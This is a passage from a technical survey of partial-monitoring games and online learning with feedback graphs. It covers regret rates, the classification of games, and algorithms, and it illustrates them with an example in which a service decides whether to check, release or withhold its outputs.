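A learner may still check many outputs in an easy game, because regret compares it with the best single action, which can be "always check". Suppose each check adds 0.2 to the loss and each bad output released adds 1. If 30% of outputs are bad, always checking loses 200,000 over a million rounds and always releasing loses 300,000, so a learner with low regret checks almost everything. If only 5% are bad, it soon releases nearly everything without checking. The game sets no limit on checks, so it describes a service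 that can make as many as it needs.

### Local and global observability

To choose between two actions, the learner needs an estimate of the difference between their losses. Global observability, the condition that separates learnable games from hopeless ones, lets the learner combine signals from all actions to estimate it. Local observability requires that, for each pair of neighbours, the learner can reconstruct the difference using only the signals of those two actions and of any other action that is also best along their whole shared border.

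With c = 0.2, releasing a bad output loses 0.8 more than checking it, and releasing a good one loses 0.2 less. A check shows whether the output is good or bad, so its signals are enough to estimate the difference in loss between these two neighbouring actions. The same is true of checking and withholding, so the game is locally observable.

When a check has a loss of c = 0.6, release and withhold are neighbours. Neither produces any information, so only a check can show which of them is better. But at their border, where half the outputs are bad, release and withhold each have an expected loss of 0.5, so checking isn't best there. Local observability counts only information from actions that are best at the border, so this game is only globally observable.

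The theorem assigns the four classes as follows:

- A game is trivial if it has no neighbours, which means that some action is best whatever happens.
- It is easy if it has neighbours and is locally observable.
- It is hard if it is globally but not locally observable.
- It is hopeless if it is not even globally observable.

The label-efficient game described earlier is the audit game with c = 1, so it is hard. The audit game would be hopeless if the service could not check at all. Apple tasting has only two actions, and their border is at 50% bad items. Accepting reveals the outcome, so the game is easy. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in the longer version of the 2010 paper, note that the √T rate was apparently new for this game. The rate holds for comparisons with always accepting or always rejecting, while the earlier apple tasting bounds assumed a perfect rule.

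### What information costs near a border

Random outcomes make it easiest to see why local observability allows regret of order √T. Bartók and colleagues describe a 2011 algorithm that compares neighbouring actions and drops an action when there is strong evidence that a neighbour is better.

Suppose each check adds a loss of 0.2 and 19% of outputs are bad, so that releasing an output has an expected loss 0.01 lower than checking it. The learner needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 checks to be confident that releasing is better. Each check adds 0.01 more loss than releasing the output, so the total extra loss is 100. If 10% of outputs were bad, about 100 checks would be enough, and the total extra loss would be 10. If 19.99% were bad, a million rounds would be too few to learn which action is better, but checking every output in those rounds would add only 100 more loss than releasing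 them all.

The worst case is a difference of 0.001, for which both calculations give 1,000. In general, a difference of δ causes regret of at most about the smaller of δT and 1/δ, which is never more than √T. Actions much worse than the best one add little regret, because the learner drops them sooner. If 5% of outputs are bad, withholding loses 0.95 and checking loses 0.2, so a few checks rule out withholding.

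When a check has a loss of 0.6, the learner also has to find out which side of the border it is on, but the extra loss from checking no longer shrinks toward zero near the border. If 49% of outputs are bad, a check loses 0.11 more than releasing, and at 49.9% it still loses 0.101 more. The learner needs more checks as the share of bad outputs gets closer to the border, and each check adds at least 0.1 in extra loss. The same trade-off gave T^(2/3) in the label-efficient game.

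Lattimore and Szepesvári's lower bound applies the same argument to every hard game. Like Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's proof for hopeless games, it uses two opposite shifts in the frequencies, each of which makes a different action better. The shifts start from the border between two neighbours that are not locally observable, so Lattimore and Szepesvári can choose them so that the signals from every action that is best on the border look the same after either shift. The learner can find out which shift occurred only by playing one of the remaining actions, each of which loses at least some fixed amount more.

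No finite game therefore has a rate such as T^0.6. At a border, the learner can get the information either from an action that is as good as any other, or only from actions that are worse by at least a fixed amount. There is also no rate between 0 and √T. Antos and colleagues prove that in any game with neighbours, an opponent can place the outcome frequencies about 1/√T away from a border, where even a learner that saw every outcome could not reliably tell which side the frequencies were on.

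### Two outcomes (2010)

The 2010 paper classified nearly all games with two outcomes. In such a game, every action either reveals the outcome completely or is silent, revealing nothing, and the cells are intervals in a row. The game is locally observable, and therefore easy, if no two silent actions have neighbouring cells. It is hard if two silent actions do have neighbouring cells but some other action reveals the outcome.

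For the easy games, Antos and colleagues give an algorithm called AppleTree. It splits the row of actions in half at a shared middle action and repeats this until only pairs are left. When a check has a loss of 0.2, the pairs are release/check and check/withhold. In each pair, one action reveals the outcome and the other gives no information about it, as in apple tasting. A standard bandit algorithm can handle such a pair because regret depends only on differences between losses. In the release/check pair, the algorithm can count every release as 0 and a check as −0.8 on a bad output and 0.2 on a good one. The learner then knows the relative loss of whichever action it takes.

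AppleTree also has to choose which pair to use. It sees outcomes only when it checks, so it uses importance weighting to estimate the share of bad outputs so far. It uses the release/check pair until the estimate rises above 60%, then switches to check/withhold, and switches back if the estimate falls below 40%. Both thresholds are well inside the 20% to 80% range where checking is best, and both pairs include checking, so an error in the estimate does little harm there.

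Each time AppleTree changes pairs, it starts the new pair with fresh weights. Otherwise, the weights in the check/withhold pair might reflect only good outputs, and if every later output were bad, the learner might not recover in time to benefit from withholding. Restarting too often would also hurt performance, but restarts are limited because the estimate is an average over all past rounds and changes more slowly as rounds accumulate. For the estimate to fall from 60% to 40%, the number of rounds must grow by half, which can happen at most about 34 times in a million rounds.

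### More than two outcomes (2011–2012)

With three outcomes, the possible frequencies form a triangle. The cells are polygons, and neighbours share an edge instead of a point. For example, the shop that charges $1, $2 or $3 and sees only whether each customer buys has three cells that meet at a point, and each pair of cells shares an edge.

Suppose 42.5% of customers have a limit of $1, 10% have a limit of $2 and 47.5% have a limit of $3. Charging $1 and charging $3 both lose 0.525 per customer on average, while charging $2 loses 0.6625. If the frequencies shift slightly, either $1 or $3 becomes the better price. To know which, the shop must find out how many customers have a limit of $2. At $1 everyone buys, so the shop learns nothing about their limits, and at $3 it sees only how many customers would pay $3. The game is hard because the shop has to charge $2 to tell customers with a $1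 limit from those with a $2 limit, at an extra loss of about 0.14 per customer.

In 2011 Bartók and others proved the classification for any number of outcomes, assuming the outcomes are random. They found the local observability condition and conjectured that it also separates easy from hard games when an opponent chooses the outcomes.

The pricing game is hard only because of the edge between $1 and $3. Bartók and colleagues (2012) gave an algorithm for random outcomes whose regret grows as in an easy game if the outcome frequencies lie in a region without such an edge. The algorithm does not require this information in advance. They also show that reasonable additional assumptions about the customers reduce regret in dynamic pricing to order √T.

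Against an opponent, the learner can't permanently drop an action, because an action that does badly at first may turn out to be the best. In 2012 Foster and Rakhlin proved the conjecture with the Neighborhood Watch algorithm, which keeps a separate set of exponential weights for each action. The set for release, for example, compares release only with its neighbours. The algorithm then combines all the sets into one probability for each action.

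Comparing neighbours is enough because if a distant action is better than release, a neighbour of release is also better, by at least a fixed share of the difference. Suppose each check incurs a loss of 0.2 and all outputs are bad. Withholding is then better than releasing by 1 per output, and checking is better than releasing by 0.8. A learner that could have gained little by replacing each action with a neighbour therefore also does well against the best action overall.

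*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) combined these results into a nearly complete classification. Lattimore and Szepesvári later found that the proofs in both this paper and Foster and Rakhlin's had mistakenly exchanged an average and a maximum. They thought the proofs could probably be repaired, but gave a simpler algorithm and a new proof instead.

### Actions that are best only on a border (2018)

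The nearly complete classification left out games such as the audit game with c = 1/2. In that game, checking is best only when exactly half the outputs are bad, and releasing and withholding are then just as good. Researchers call such an action degenerate. Lattimore and Szepesvári see no reason why games with degenerate actions should be less important than others. For one game with two outcomes and a degenerate action that reveals them, Antos and colleagues could say only that the regret lies between order √T and order T^(2/3).

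At c = 1/2, release and withhold are neighbours and neither gives a signal, as in the hard case. But checking is now as good as either at the border between them, so its signals can be used to compare the two. The game is therefore locally observable, and Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that it is easy.

The older algorithm doesn't achieve regret of order √T because its weights cover only actions that can be the sole best choice, so it takes a degenerate action only at a fixed exploration rate that is too low. Lattimore and Szepesvári's version transfers some probability to the degenerate action without changing the expected loss.

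Suppose the weights give releasing a probability of 90% and withholding 10%. The algorithm moves about 1.7 percentage points from each to checking, which then has a probability of about 3.3%. If the output is bad, releasing has a loss of 1 and withholding has none, so releasing less often lowers the expected loss by about 0.017. Checking has a loss of 1/2, which adds the same amount back. If the output is good, releasing and withholding swap losses, and the changes again cancel. The algorithm therefore gets information from checking without raising its expected loss. It checks more when the probabilities of releasing and withholding are closer, because the amount it moves increases with the smaller of the two.

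### Ranking documents when people label only the top results

Two actions with identical losses may produce different signals, which can make a game much easier. Zhang and Tewari (2023) found this for search results in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*. In their game, a system ranks the same m documents in every round, and human annotators say whether each of the first k is relevant. The game's class depends on how ranking quality is measured.

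Suppose there are ten documents and the loss is the number of pairs in which an irrelevant document ranks above a relevant one. Two rankings are neighbours if they differ only by a swap of two adjacent documents. To decide which of two documents should be fifth and which sixth, the system must find out how often each is relevant. If the annotators label only the first document, the system has to move each of the two to the top to learn about it, which changes the rest of the ranking and can add far more loss than putting them in the wrong order. The game is hard if the annotators label the top k documents for any k up to 8, and easy if they label nine or all ten.

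Now suppose the system is judged only by how many of its first three documents are relevant. It can put any of the three at the top without changing the loss, so it can learn about each in turn from a single label per round. The game is therefore easy even for k = 1. An algorithm that kept only one ranking from each group with the same loss would lose this advantage.

### What the rates leave out

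The classification describes how regret grows as T becomes large, but the constants can matter more in practice. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof for easy games, the regret bound includes a constant that depends on the game's matrices and can be arbitrarily large. This constant comes from comparing distant actions through their neighbours.

For the audit game with c = 0.2, their formula gives 20 for this number, and the regret bound over a million rounds is about 167,000. The 2006 forecaster, which guarantees only T^(2/3), has a bound of about 64,000 in the same game. The √T bound is lower only after about 300 million rounds. Much of the √T bound's size comes from the generality of the formula. Comparing the three actions directly shows that 20 can be replaced by 1.25, which lowers the bound to about 25,000. Lattimore and Szepesvári left open whether the large constants are unavoidable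 for easy games in general. In 2019 they removed the constants from the bounds, along with a logarithmic factor, but again did not construct an algorithm.

The line between easy and hard games is also less sharp than the table of classes suggests. The audit game is easy at c = 0.49 and hard at c = 0.51, but at c = 0.51 a check at the border loses only 0.01 more than the other actions. Repeating the earlier calculation with this extra loss gives regret of order 0.01^(1/3) × T^(2/3), or about 2,200 in a million rounds, compared with about 1,000 for an easy game. For sequences shorter than about 10,000 rounds, raising c from 0.49 to 0.51 makes no real difference.

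The class also depends on which outcomes are possible. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) shows that the four classes also apply to a broader family of games, in which losses and signals depend linearly on unknown parameters. It gives an example in which the same two matrices lead to zero regret or to regret proportional to T, depending on the values the parameters may take. Likewise, in the audit game, if a check incurs a loss of 0.6 and the service knows that at most 40% of its outputs will be bad, releasing is always best and the service has nothing to learn.

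### What to aim for in a hopeless game

In a hopeless game every learner's worst-case regret is proportional to T, so the classification doesn't distinguish between learners, but some still do better than others. In a million rounds of the audit game without checks, a service that always releases has a regret of 1,000,000 if all outputs are bad. One that tosses a fair coin for each output has an expected regret of at most 500,000.

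Rustichini's weaker benchmark is the lowest average loss that a learner could guarantee from the signal frequencies alone. If no outputs are checked, this loss is 50% per output, which tossing a coin achieves exactly. Lattimore and Szepesvári list a finer measure of regret for hopeless games as an open problem.

A game can be hopeless even when the service can buy checks, for example if the reviewer notices only obvious faults. Suppose a check costs 1, 10% of outputs have obvious faults, either 30% or 50% have hidden faults, and the rest are good. If 30% have hidden faults, releasing loses 0.4 per output and withholding loses 0.6. If 50% do, releasing loses 0.6 and withholding loses 0.4. The signals are the same in both cases, as on the cold and hot days in the greenhouse. The service's expected regret over a million rounds is therefore at least 100,000 in one of the two cases, however many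 checks it buys. Rustichini's benchmark is still 50%, so the reviewer's reports do not improve on a coin toss. A second test that revealed the hidden faults would make the game hard instead of hopeless, even if the test were very expensive.

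## Feedback graphs: when one check reveals related losses (from 2011)

The classification of partial monitoring games gives the rate at which regret grows with T, but the constants can be enormous, and it is often unclear how they depend on the number of actions. Researchers know more about a narrower family of problems, in which the only signals are losses and each action reveals the losses of certain others. *From Bandits to Experts* (Mannor and Shamir, 2011) introduced this family to cover the cases between bandit and full feedback.

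Their main example is web advertising. A site that shows an ad gets only bandit feedback, since it can't see whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. But someone who clicks on an ad for a holiday in Hawaii would probably also have clicked on an ad for a similar holiday there.

A feedback graph records which losses each action reveals. Each action is a point, and an arrow from a to b means that playing a reveals the loss of b. An arrow from an action to itself, called a self-loop, means that playing the action reveals its own loss. A graph with a self-loop at every action and no other arrows describes bandit feedback, and a graph with every possible arrow describes full feedback.

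### A hundred answers in ten groups

Suppose a service can give 100 kinds of answer, in ten groups of ten, and a reviewer checks every answer it gives. From one check, the reviewer can work out the loss each of the other nine answers in that group would have caused, but learns nothing about the other groups. In the graph, each answer has arrows to itself and to the rest of its group.

Mannor and Shamir's first algorithm, ExpBan, combines two standard methods. It runs exponential weights within each group, because one check reveals every loss in the group, and it uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the ten groups as if each were a single action. The regret therefore depends on the number of groups, 10, rather than the number of actions, 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is √(10 × 1,000,000), or about 3,162, compared with 10,000 under bandit feedback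 and 1,000 under full feedback.

Most graphs don't divide neatly into groups of actions that all reveal each other. For example, action a may reveal b, and b may reveal c, although a reveals nothing about c. ExpBan still has to split the actions into such groups, and it ignores any arrows between groups. Finding the best split is also computationally hard in general.

A single set of weights over all the actions avoids the split. After each round, the learner uses the estimate

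estimated loss of i = (loss of i) / P(i) if it sees that loss, and 0 otherwise

where P(i) is the total probability of all the actions that reveal i. This is ordinary importance weighting, except that the loss of i can now come to light in several ways. If the learner plays each of the 100 answers with probability 1%, it sees the loss of each with probability 10%. An observed loss of 1 then counts as 10, whereas under bandit feedback it would count as 100.

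The regret depends on how noisy these estimates are. In the usual proof for exponential weights, the noise in one round is proportional to the sum of p(i)/P(i) over all actions, where p(i) is the probability of playing i. Under bandit feedback P(i) equals p(i), so every term is 1 and the sum is 100. Under full feedback P(i) is 1, so the sum is 1. With ten groups, the terms in each group add up to 1, so the sum is 10.

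For other graphs, the sum depends on the independence number α, the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them. If all arrows run both ways and every action has a self-loop, the sum is at most α. Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, prove a more general version by removing actions in steps. At each step, they choose the remaining action whose loss the learner is least likely to see and remove it with all its remaining neighbours, until no actions are left. The probabilities of the actions removed in a step add up to at most the P of the chosen action, and none of them has a smaller P, so their terms add up to at most 1. The chosen actions have no arrows between them, so there are at most α steps.

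With N actions, the regret bound is therefore

(ln N)/η + ηαT/2

which is √(2αT ln N) for the best η. With the constants and logarithms included, this is about 9,600 for the ten groups, 30,300 for bandit feedback and 3,000 for full feedback.

When the actions form equal groups and choosing one reveals the losses of the m others in its group, α is N/(m + 1). *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses this formula to show that seeing m additional losses per round lowers a regret bound by a factor of about √m.

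Mannor and Shamir also proved that no learner can guarantee regret below order √(αT) on a fixed graph. An opponent can choose α actions with no arrows between them and make all the others bad. The learner then faces a bandit problem with α actions.

### Arrows that run only one way

Suppose a wholesaler decides how many newspapers, from 1 to 100, to send to a kiosk. If it sends 60 and they sell out, it doesn't know how many more the kiosk could have sold, but it knows what it would have earned by sending any smaller number. In the feedback graph, each quantity therefore has arrows to itself and to all smaller quantities.

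Any two order sizes have an arrow between them, so α is 1. But no two reveal each other's losses, so ExpBan would treat them as 100 separate groups. Mannor and Shamir's better algorithm had the same weakness when arrows run one way. They conjectured that α was not the right measure for such graphs, but Alon and others later proved that it is, up to logarithmic factors. For the wholesaler, using α instead of the number of groups lowers the bound by a factor of ten.

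One-way arrows make the estimates noisier. If each order size has half the probability of the next smaller one, P(i) is about twice p(i) for nearly all of them, and the sum of p(i)/P(i) is about 50 even though α is 1. A small amount of random exploration prevents this by keeping every probability above a minimum, so that the sum is at most α times a logarithmic factor.

Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, describes another solution, an algorithm called Exp3-IX. It adds a small constant to P(i) in the estimate, which limits the size of the estimates without explicit exploration. Exp3-IX also doesn't need the graph before it acts, which helps if the graph changes from round to round.

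### Three classes of graph

In all these examples the learner sees the loss of the action it plays. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, dropped this assumption and classified every graph. Their classification rests on how the learner can see the loss of each action:

- An action is observable if at least one arrow points to it, possibly its own self-loop.
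- It is strongly observable if it has a self-loop or if every other action has an arrow to it.
- It is weakly observable if it is observable but not strongly observable.

A graph is strongly observable if all its actions are. It is weakly observable if all its actions are observable but some only weakly, and unobservable if some action has no arrow pointing to it. The weak domination number δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the weakly observable ones. For a fixed graph that the learner knows, and T of at least N³, the rates are:

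| Graph | Lowest regret a learner can guarantee, ignoring logarithms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | √(αT) | full feedback (α = 1), bandit (α = N), apple tasting (α = 1) |
| Weakly observable | δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | label-efficient prediction (δ = 1) |
| Unobservable | order T | a service that never checks its outputs |

In the apple tasting graph, accepting has arrows to itself and to rejecting, and rejecting has no outgoing arrows. Rejecting lacks a self-loop, but the only other action reveals its loss, so the graph is strongly observable and the regret rate is √T.

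In the label-efficient graph, a check has arrows to itself and to both answers, while the answers have no outgoing arrows. The learner can see the loss of "yes" only by checking, so "yes" is weakly observable. A check reveals every loss, so δ is 1 and the rate is T^(2/3).

With 100 possible answers instead of two, δ would still be 1. But suppose the answers come from eight fields, and each needs its own specialist, who can judge only the answers in that field. Then δ is 8, and the rate doubles. The trade-off between checks and errors is the same as with a single reviewer, but getting the same information takes δ times as many checks, because each specialist has to make as many as the single reviewer did. This raises the rate by a factor of δ^(1/3). Alon and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3.G, achieves this rate by exploring only the δ actions that provide the missing information.

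A learner can also do well without ever seeing its own loss. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who stands in one of N places each day. Criminals leave when they see him, before he notices them, and in the evening he gets a report of the crimes committed everywhere else. He never knows whether his presence prevented a crime. Yet he can keep his regret over T days to at most 5√(T ln N), the same order as with full feedback.

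The case is difficult when the officer nearly always stands in the same place. If he is there on 99% of days, he sees what happens there without him on only 1% of days, so each of those observations counts 100 times. But a place with 99% of the weight keeps most of it unless its estimated loss changes a great deal, so even a very noisy estimate has little effect on his choices.

### How a missing arrow changes the exponent

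With full feedback on three actions, A, B and C, each action reveals all three losses. If only A's self-loop is removed, the graph is still strongly observable, because B and C both reveal A's loss. The same is true if only the arrow from B to A is removed, because A still reveals its own loss. But if both are removed, only C reveals A's loss. When C always causes a loss of 1, the learner must take that loss every time it compares A with B, as in label-efficient prediction. Removing both arrows raises the regret rate from √T to T^(2/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000 in a million rounds.

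Removing a single arrow from the graph can change the rate. Suppose 99 actions reveal only their own losses and one further action reveals every loss. This graph is strongly observable with α = 99, so the rate is √(99T). Removing the self-loop from one of the 99 makes the graph weakly observable with δ = 1, and the rate becomes T^(2/3).

For a million rounds, these formulas give 9,950 and 10,000, so the missing arrow makes almost no difference. For a billion, they give about 315,000 and 1,000,000. The two rates cross near T = N³, which is why the theorem requires T to be at least that large. With fewer rounds, a learner may do better by relying on the revealing action even if all the self-loops are present.

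### Unreliable arrows

A check on one answer may reveal the losses of related answers only approximately. *Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026) studies a model in which the learner can estimate a neighbour's reward only to within ε. A learner relying on these estimates may settle on an action that is worse than the best one by about ε per round. In the example with ten groups, an error of 0.01 could add about 10,000 to the regret over a million rounds, which is more than the groups save.

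Random noise does less harm because it averages out. Kocák, Neu and Valko (2016), in *Online learning with noisy side observations*, weight each arrow by the quality of its information. Their algorithm has regret of order √(α\*T), where α\* is a version of the independence number that accounts for these weights. The algorithm doesn't require α\* as an input.

An arrow may also fail altogether in some rounds. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sensor that picks up readings from other sensors only when the weather and their batteries allow it. Each arrow works with its own fixed probability, which the learner doesn't know. The learner chooses a threshold ε and ignores all arrows whose probability is below ε. The rate is √(αT/ε) if the remaining graph is strongly observable with independence number α, and (δ/ε)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if it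 is weakly observable.

Suppose that in the ten groups the service always sees the loss of the answer it gave, but sees the losses of the other nine in that group only half the time. If it uses all the arrows, α/ε is 10/0.5 = 20. If it ignores the unreliable ones, α/ε is 100/1 = 100, so it should use them. The rate over a long sequence is then √2 times what it would be if the arrows always worked. At a reliability of 10%, both choices give 100, and below that, ignoring the other answers gives the smaller value. Esposito and colleagues also give a more refined bound for a learner that sees after each round which arrows worked.

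In label-efficient prediction, a check might fail because the reviewer doesn't respond. If only a quarter of checks succeed, δ/ε is 4 instead of 1, and the rate rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The increase is less than fourfold because the learner accepts a somewhat less accurate estimate rather than making four times as many checks.

Esposito and colleagues' learner first plays every action in turn to estimate how often each arrow works, then treats the estimated graph as the true one. This method succeeds only if the arrows it needs work often enough. If removing the arrows that work less often than about N³/T makes the graph unobservable, any learner's regret is proportional to T.

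### When the learner never sees the graph

Computing P(i) requires knowing which other actions would have revealed the loss of i, but the learner often observes only what its own action revealed. Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs*, give the example of a shop that posts prices. A sale shows that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, but the full graph depends on the most the customer would pay, which the shop doesn't know.

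When an opponent chooses both the losses and the graphs, the additional observations can be worthless. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an opponent can force any learner to have regret of at least √(NT)/32, even if no graph has an independence number above 9. This is the order of the bandit rate, which a learner can achieve using only the loss of the action it chose.

The opponent hides some of the best action's successes. Suppose the best action is wrong 40% of the time and all the others 50%. When the best action is wrong, the opponent always lets the other actions reveal it. When it is right, they reveal it only two thirds of the time. A learner playing another action sees the best one err in 40% of rounds and succeed in 40%, and sees nothing in the remaining 20%. For every other action, the opponent hides the loss in 20% of rounds at random, so the learner again sees 40% errors and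 40% successes, and can identify the best action only by playing it.

If self-loops can also be missing, even two actions can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose one action always causes a loss of 1/2, and the other causes a loss of 1 with probability either 3/8 or 5/8. By choosing which rounds to hide, the opponent can make both cases look the same whichever action the learner plays. The expected regret over T rounds is then at least T/16, or 62,500 in a million rounds, although every graph in the sequence is strongly observable.

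This requires the opponent to know the losses when he chooses what to hide. If the losses are random and independent of the graphs, the learner achieves regret of order √(αT), ignoring logarithms, without seeing any graph. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm plays a random action, crosses off every action whose loss it sees, and repeats this with the remaining actions until none are left. It needs about α ln N rounds to see every action's loss once, or exactly ten rounds in the example with ten groups. After enough sweeps, it drops the actions that are clearly worse and continues with the others.

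Seeing the graph only after acting can also increase regret. Alon and colleagues consider graphs in which all actions but one are easy to observe. Only one other action reveals the remaining action's loss, and that revealing action changes every round. Although δ is always 1, the learner has to guess which action to play, and its regret is of order N^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Seeing the graph late does not cause this increase when the graphs are strongly observable.

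### Smaller logarithms and random losses

The bound √(2αT ln N) is too high when the graph has few arrows. In the bandit problem, learners can achieve order √(NT) without the logarithm, but with full feedback the factor √(ln N) is unavoidable. Eldowa and colleagues found a bound that covers both cases when all arrows run both ways, of order

√(αT × (1 + ln(N/α)))

For the ten groups, this lowers the rate from 6,786 to 5,747, ignoring constants. When α is close to N, their algorithm reduces the weights of bad actions less sharply than exponential weights do, so it keeps trying actions that seem bad. They also prove that for some sequences of graphs with independence number α, the regret is at least of order √(αT × ln N / ln α), or 4,472 here. The exact rate lies between these two figures and is still unknown.

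All these rates are for the worst case. If the losses are random and one action is better than every other by at least Δ on average, regret can grow much more slowly than √T. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give an algorithm that doesn't need to be told whether the losses are random or adversarial. On strongly observable graphs, its regret is of order √(αT), ignoring logarithms, for adversarial losses and α(ln T)³/Δ for random ones. If an opponent alters some of the random losses, the regret rises gradually with the amount of change. On weakly observable graphs, a similar algorithm has regret of order δ(ln T)²/Δ² for random losses, plus a term that matters less in long sequences.

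The guarantee for random losses only becomes useful in extremely long sequences. With ten groups and Δ = 0.1, it is about 264,000 for a million rounds, compared with 3,162 for adversarial losses, and it becomes the smaller of the two only after several hundred billion rounds. The learner has both guarantees at once, though, and its actual regret on random losses may be well below the bound.

### Paying to change actions

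A learner that randomizes in every round may change its action constantly, which is a problem if each change means replacing a deployed model. Suppose each change adds 1 to the learner's loss, as much as the worst error. With full feedback, regret still grows at the rate √T, because the learner can switch rarely and still see every action's loss. With bandit feedback, the rate rises to N^(1/3) × T^(2/3), because the learner can compare two actions only by switching between them.

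Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues determined the rate for every graph, up to logarithmic factors, in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026). The rate stays at √T if, for every pair of actions, one of the two reveals the losses of both. For all other observable graphs it is γ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where γ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the losses. The ten groups do not meet this condition because no answer reveals anything about another group. With γ = 10, their rate over a million rounds rises from 3,162 to about 21,500.

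An action that reveals every loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rate of √T. Suppose A reveals itself and B, B reveals itself and C, and C reveals itself and A. No action reveals all three losses, but the learner can compare any two actions while playing one of them, so the rate is √T. Now suppose R reveals everything, while U and V reveal only themselves. If R is a bad action, the learner can compare U with V only by switching between them or by accepting the losses from R, and the rate is T^(2/3).

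Apple tasting meets the condition, which is surprising because a learner that usually rejects has to switch to accepting whenever it wants information. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The learner rejects by default. In each round, it starts accepting with a small probability κ.
2. It continues to accept as long as accepting has caused less loss than rejecting would have since it started.
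3. Once this is no longer true, it goes back to rejecting.

Each completed run of acceptances adds at most 1 to the loss and requires two switches. With κ = 1/√T, or 0.1% for a million rounds, the learner starts at most about 1,000 runs, so losses and switches together total at most about 3,000. If accepting permanently becomes the better action, the learner misses on average at most 1/κ = 1,000 chances to start a run that would last to the end, and loses at most 1 from each. Both amounts are of order √T. A method that always accepted for a fixed number of rounds would have regret of order T^(2/3), because it couldn't stop early when accepting went badly or continue when it went well.

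For larger graphs, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use a variant in which each comparison only slightly changes the probability of moving to another action. They have also published a version of their mathematical results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

### When the best action has a small loss

If the best action's total loss L is much smaller than T, regret can be much lower than √(αT). *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of order √(αL) + α, ignoring logarithms, for all strongly observable graphs. If the best of the 100 answers has a total loss of 10,000 in a million rounds, the rate for the ten groups is about 326 instead of 3,162.

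Earlier bounds of this kind depended on the number of groups whose members all reveal each other. The new bound is close to them for the ten groups, but much lower for the newspaper wholesaler, whose 100 order sizes are all separate groups. With L = 10,000, the best earlier bound for the wholesaler is about 1,000 and the new one is about 100.

To achieve this, Zhang and colleagues' learner lowers the probability of playing actions whose losses it is unlikely to see. But the chance of seeing a loss depends on the probabilities of all the actions, so the learner has to find a self-consistent set of probabilities. It recalculates them repeatedly and gets close enough in a reasonable amount of computing time.

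No comparable bound is possible for weakly observable graphs. In label-efficient prediction, suppose one answer has been right in every round so far. A bound that depended on L would then allow the learner only a few checks, since each check adds as much loss as an error. An opponent could make that answer wrong during the long gaps between checks without the learner noticing.

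## Algorithms that compute how much to explore (from 2019)

The 2006 forecaster fixes its exploration rate before the first round. In the label-efficient game, it therefore explores about 21,000 times in a million rounds even if "yes" is right 99% of the time, when a dozen checks would be nearly enough to show that "yes" is the better answer. The later algorithms for easy games have a better regret rate but very large constants. The 2012 algorithm of Bartók and colleagues adjusts its exploration to the evidence, but it works only for random outcomes. From 2019, researchers expressed the trade-off between loss and information as a quantity that the learner can minimize in every round.

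### Regret per unit of information

Russo and Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling for bandit problems in 2014. Kirschner and colleagues showed that one version of it comes close to the best possible rate in every class of game with finitely many actions, provided the outcomes are random. In each round, the learner chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimize

(expected regret)² / (expected information)

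The algorithm estimates each action's regret as the largest value that fits the data. It measures the information from an action by how much the action's signal will shrink the set of possibilities, on a logarithmic scale.

Take the label-efficient game, where a check loses 1, and suppose "yes" has been right in about 60% of checks so far. Let δ be the estimated regret of answering "yes", Δ that of a check, and I the information from a check. If the learner checks with probability p and otherwise answers "yes", the ratio is

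(δ + p(Δ − δ))² / (pI)

This is smallest at p = δ/(Δ − δ), or at p = 1 if that number exceeds 1. As the checks accumulate, the range of plausible values narrows:

| Plausible share of rounds in which "yes" is right | δ | Δ | Probability of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 40–80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 49–71% | 0.02 | 0.71 | 2.9% |
| 55–65% | 0 | 0.65 | 0% |

In the second row, "yes" may be right only 40% of the time. It would then lose 0.6 per round and "no" would lose 0.4, so δ is 0.2. If "yes" is right 80% of the time, a check loses 1 and "yes" loses 0.2, so Δ is 0.8. The learner checks just often enough that the extra loss from checks, p(Δ − δ), equals the possible loss from the wrong answer, δ. Checks are therefore worthwhile early on, but not once the whole range lies above 50%. The learner may still check again later, because the algorithm requires more confidence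 over time, which slowly widens the range.

Optimism and Thompson sampling, two standard bandit methods, would fail here because they play only actions that might be the best. Checking is never the best action in this game, so they would never check.

The regret bound follows from the ratio. In each round, the expected regret is the square root of the ratio times the information. Adding up the rounds gives

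regret ≤ √(T × average ratio × total information)

apart from a small term for estimation errors. The total information grows very slowly. For a single unknown number, a million checks add up to about 6.9 units, of which the first check supplies 0.35. If the ratio stays below some constant, as it does in easy games, the regret is therefore of order √T, ignoring logarithms.

In the label-efficient game, the ratio grows like √m with the number of checks m. After m checks, δ is of order 1/√m and another check provides about 1/(2m) units of information, while Δ stays above 1/2. The ratio stays bounded if the regret is cubed instead of squared, which gives regret of order T^(2/3). The probabilities that minimize the squared ratio also bring the cubed ratio within a factor of two of its minimum, so the learner can use the same rule in easy and hard games.

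### Exploration against an opponent

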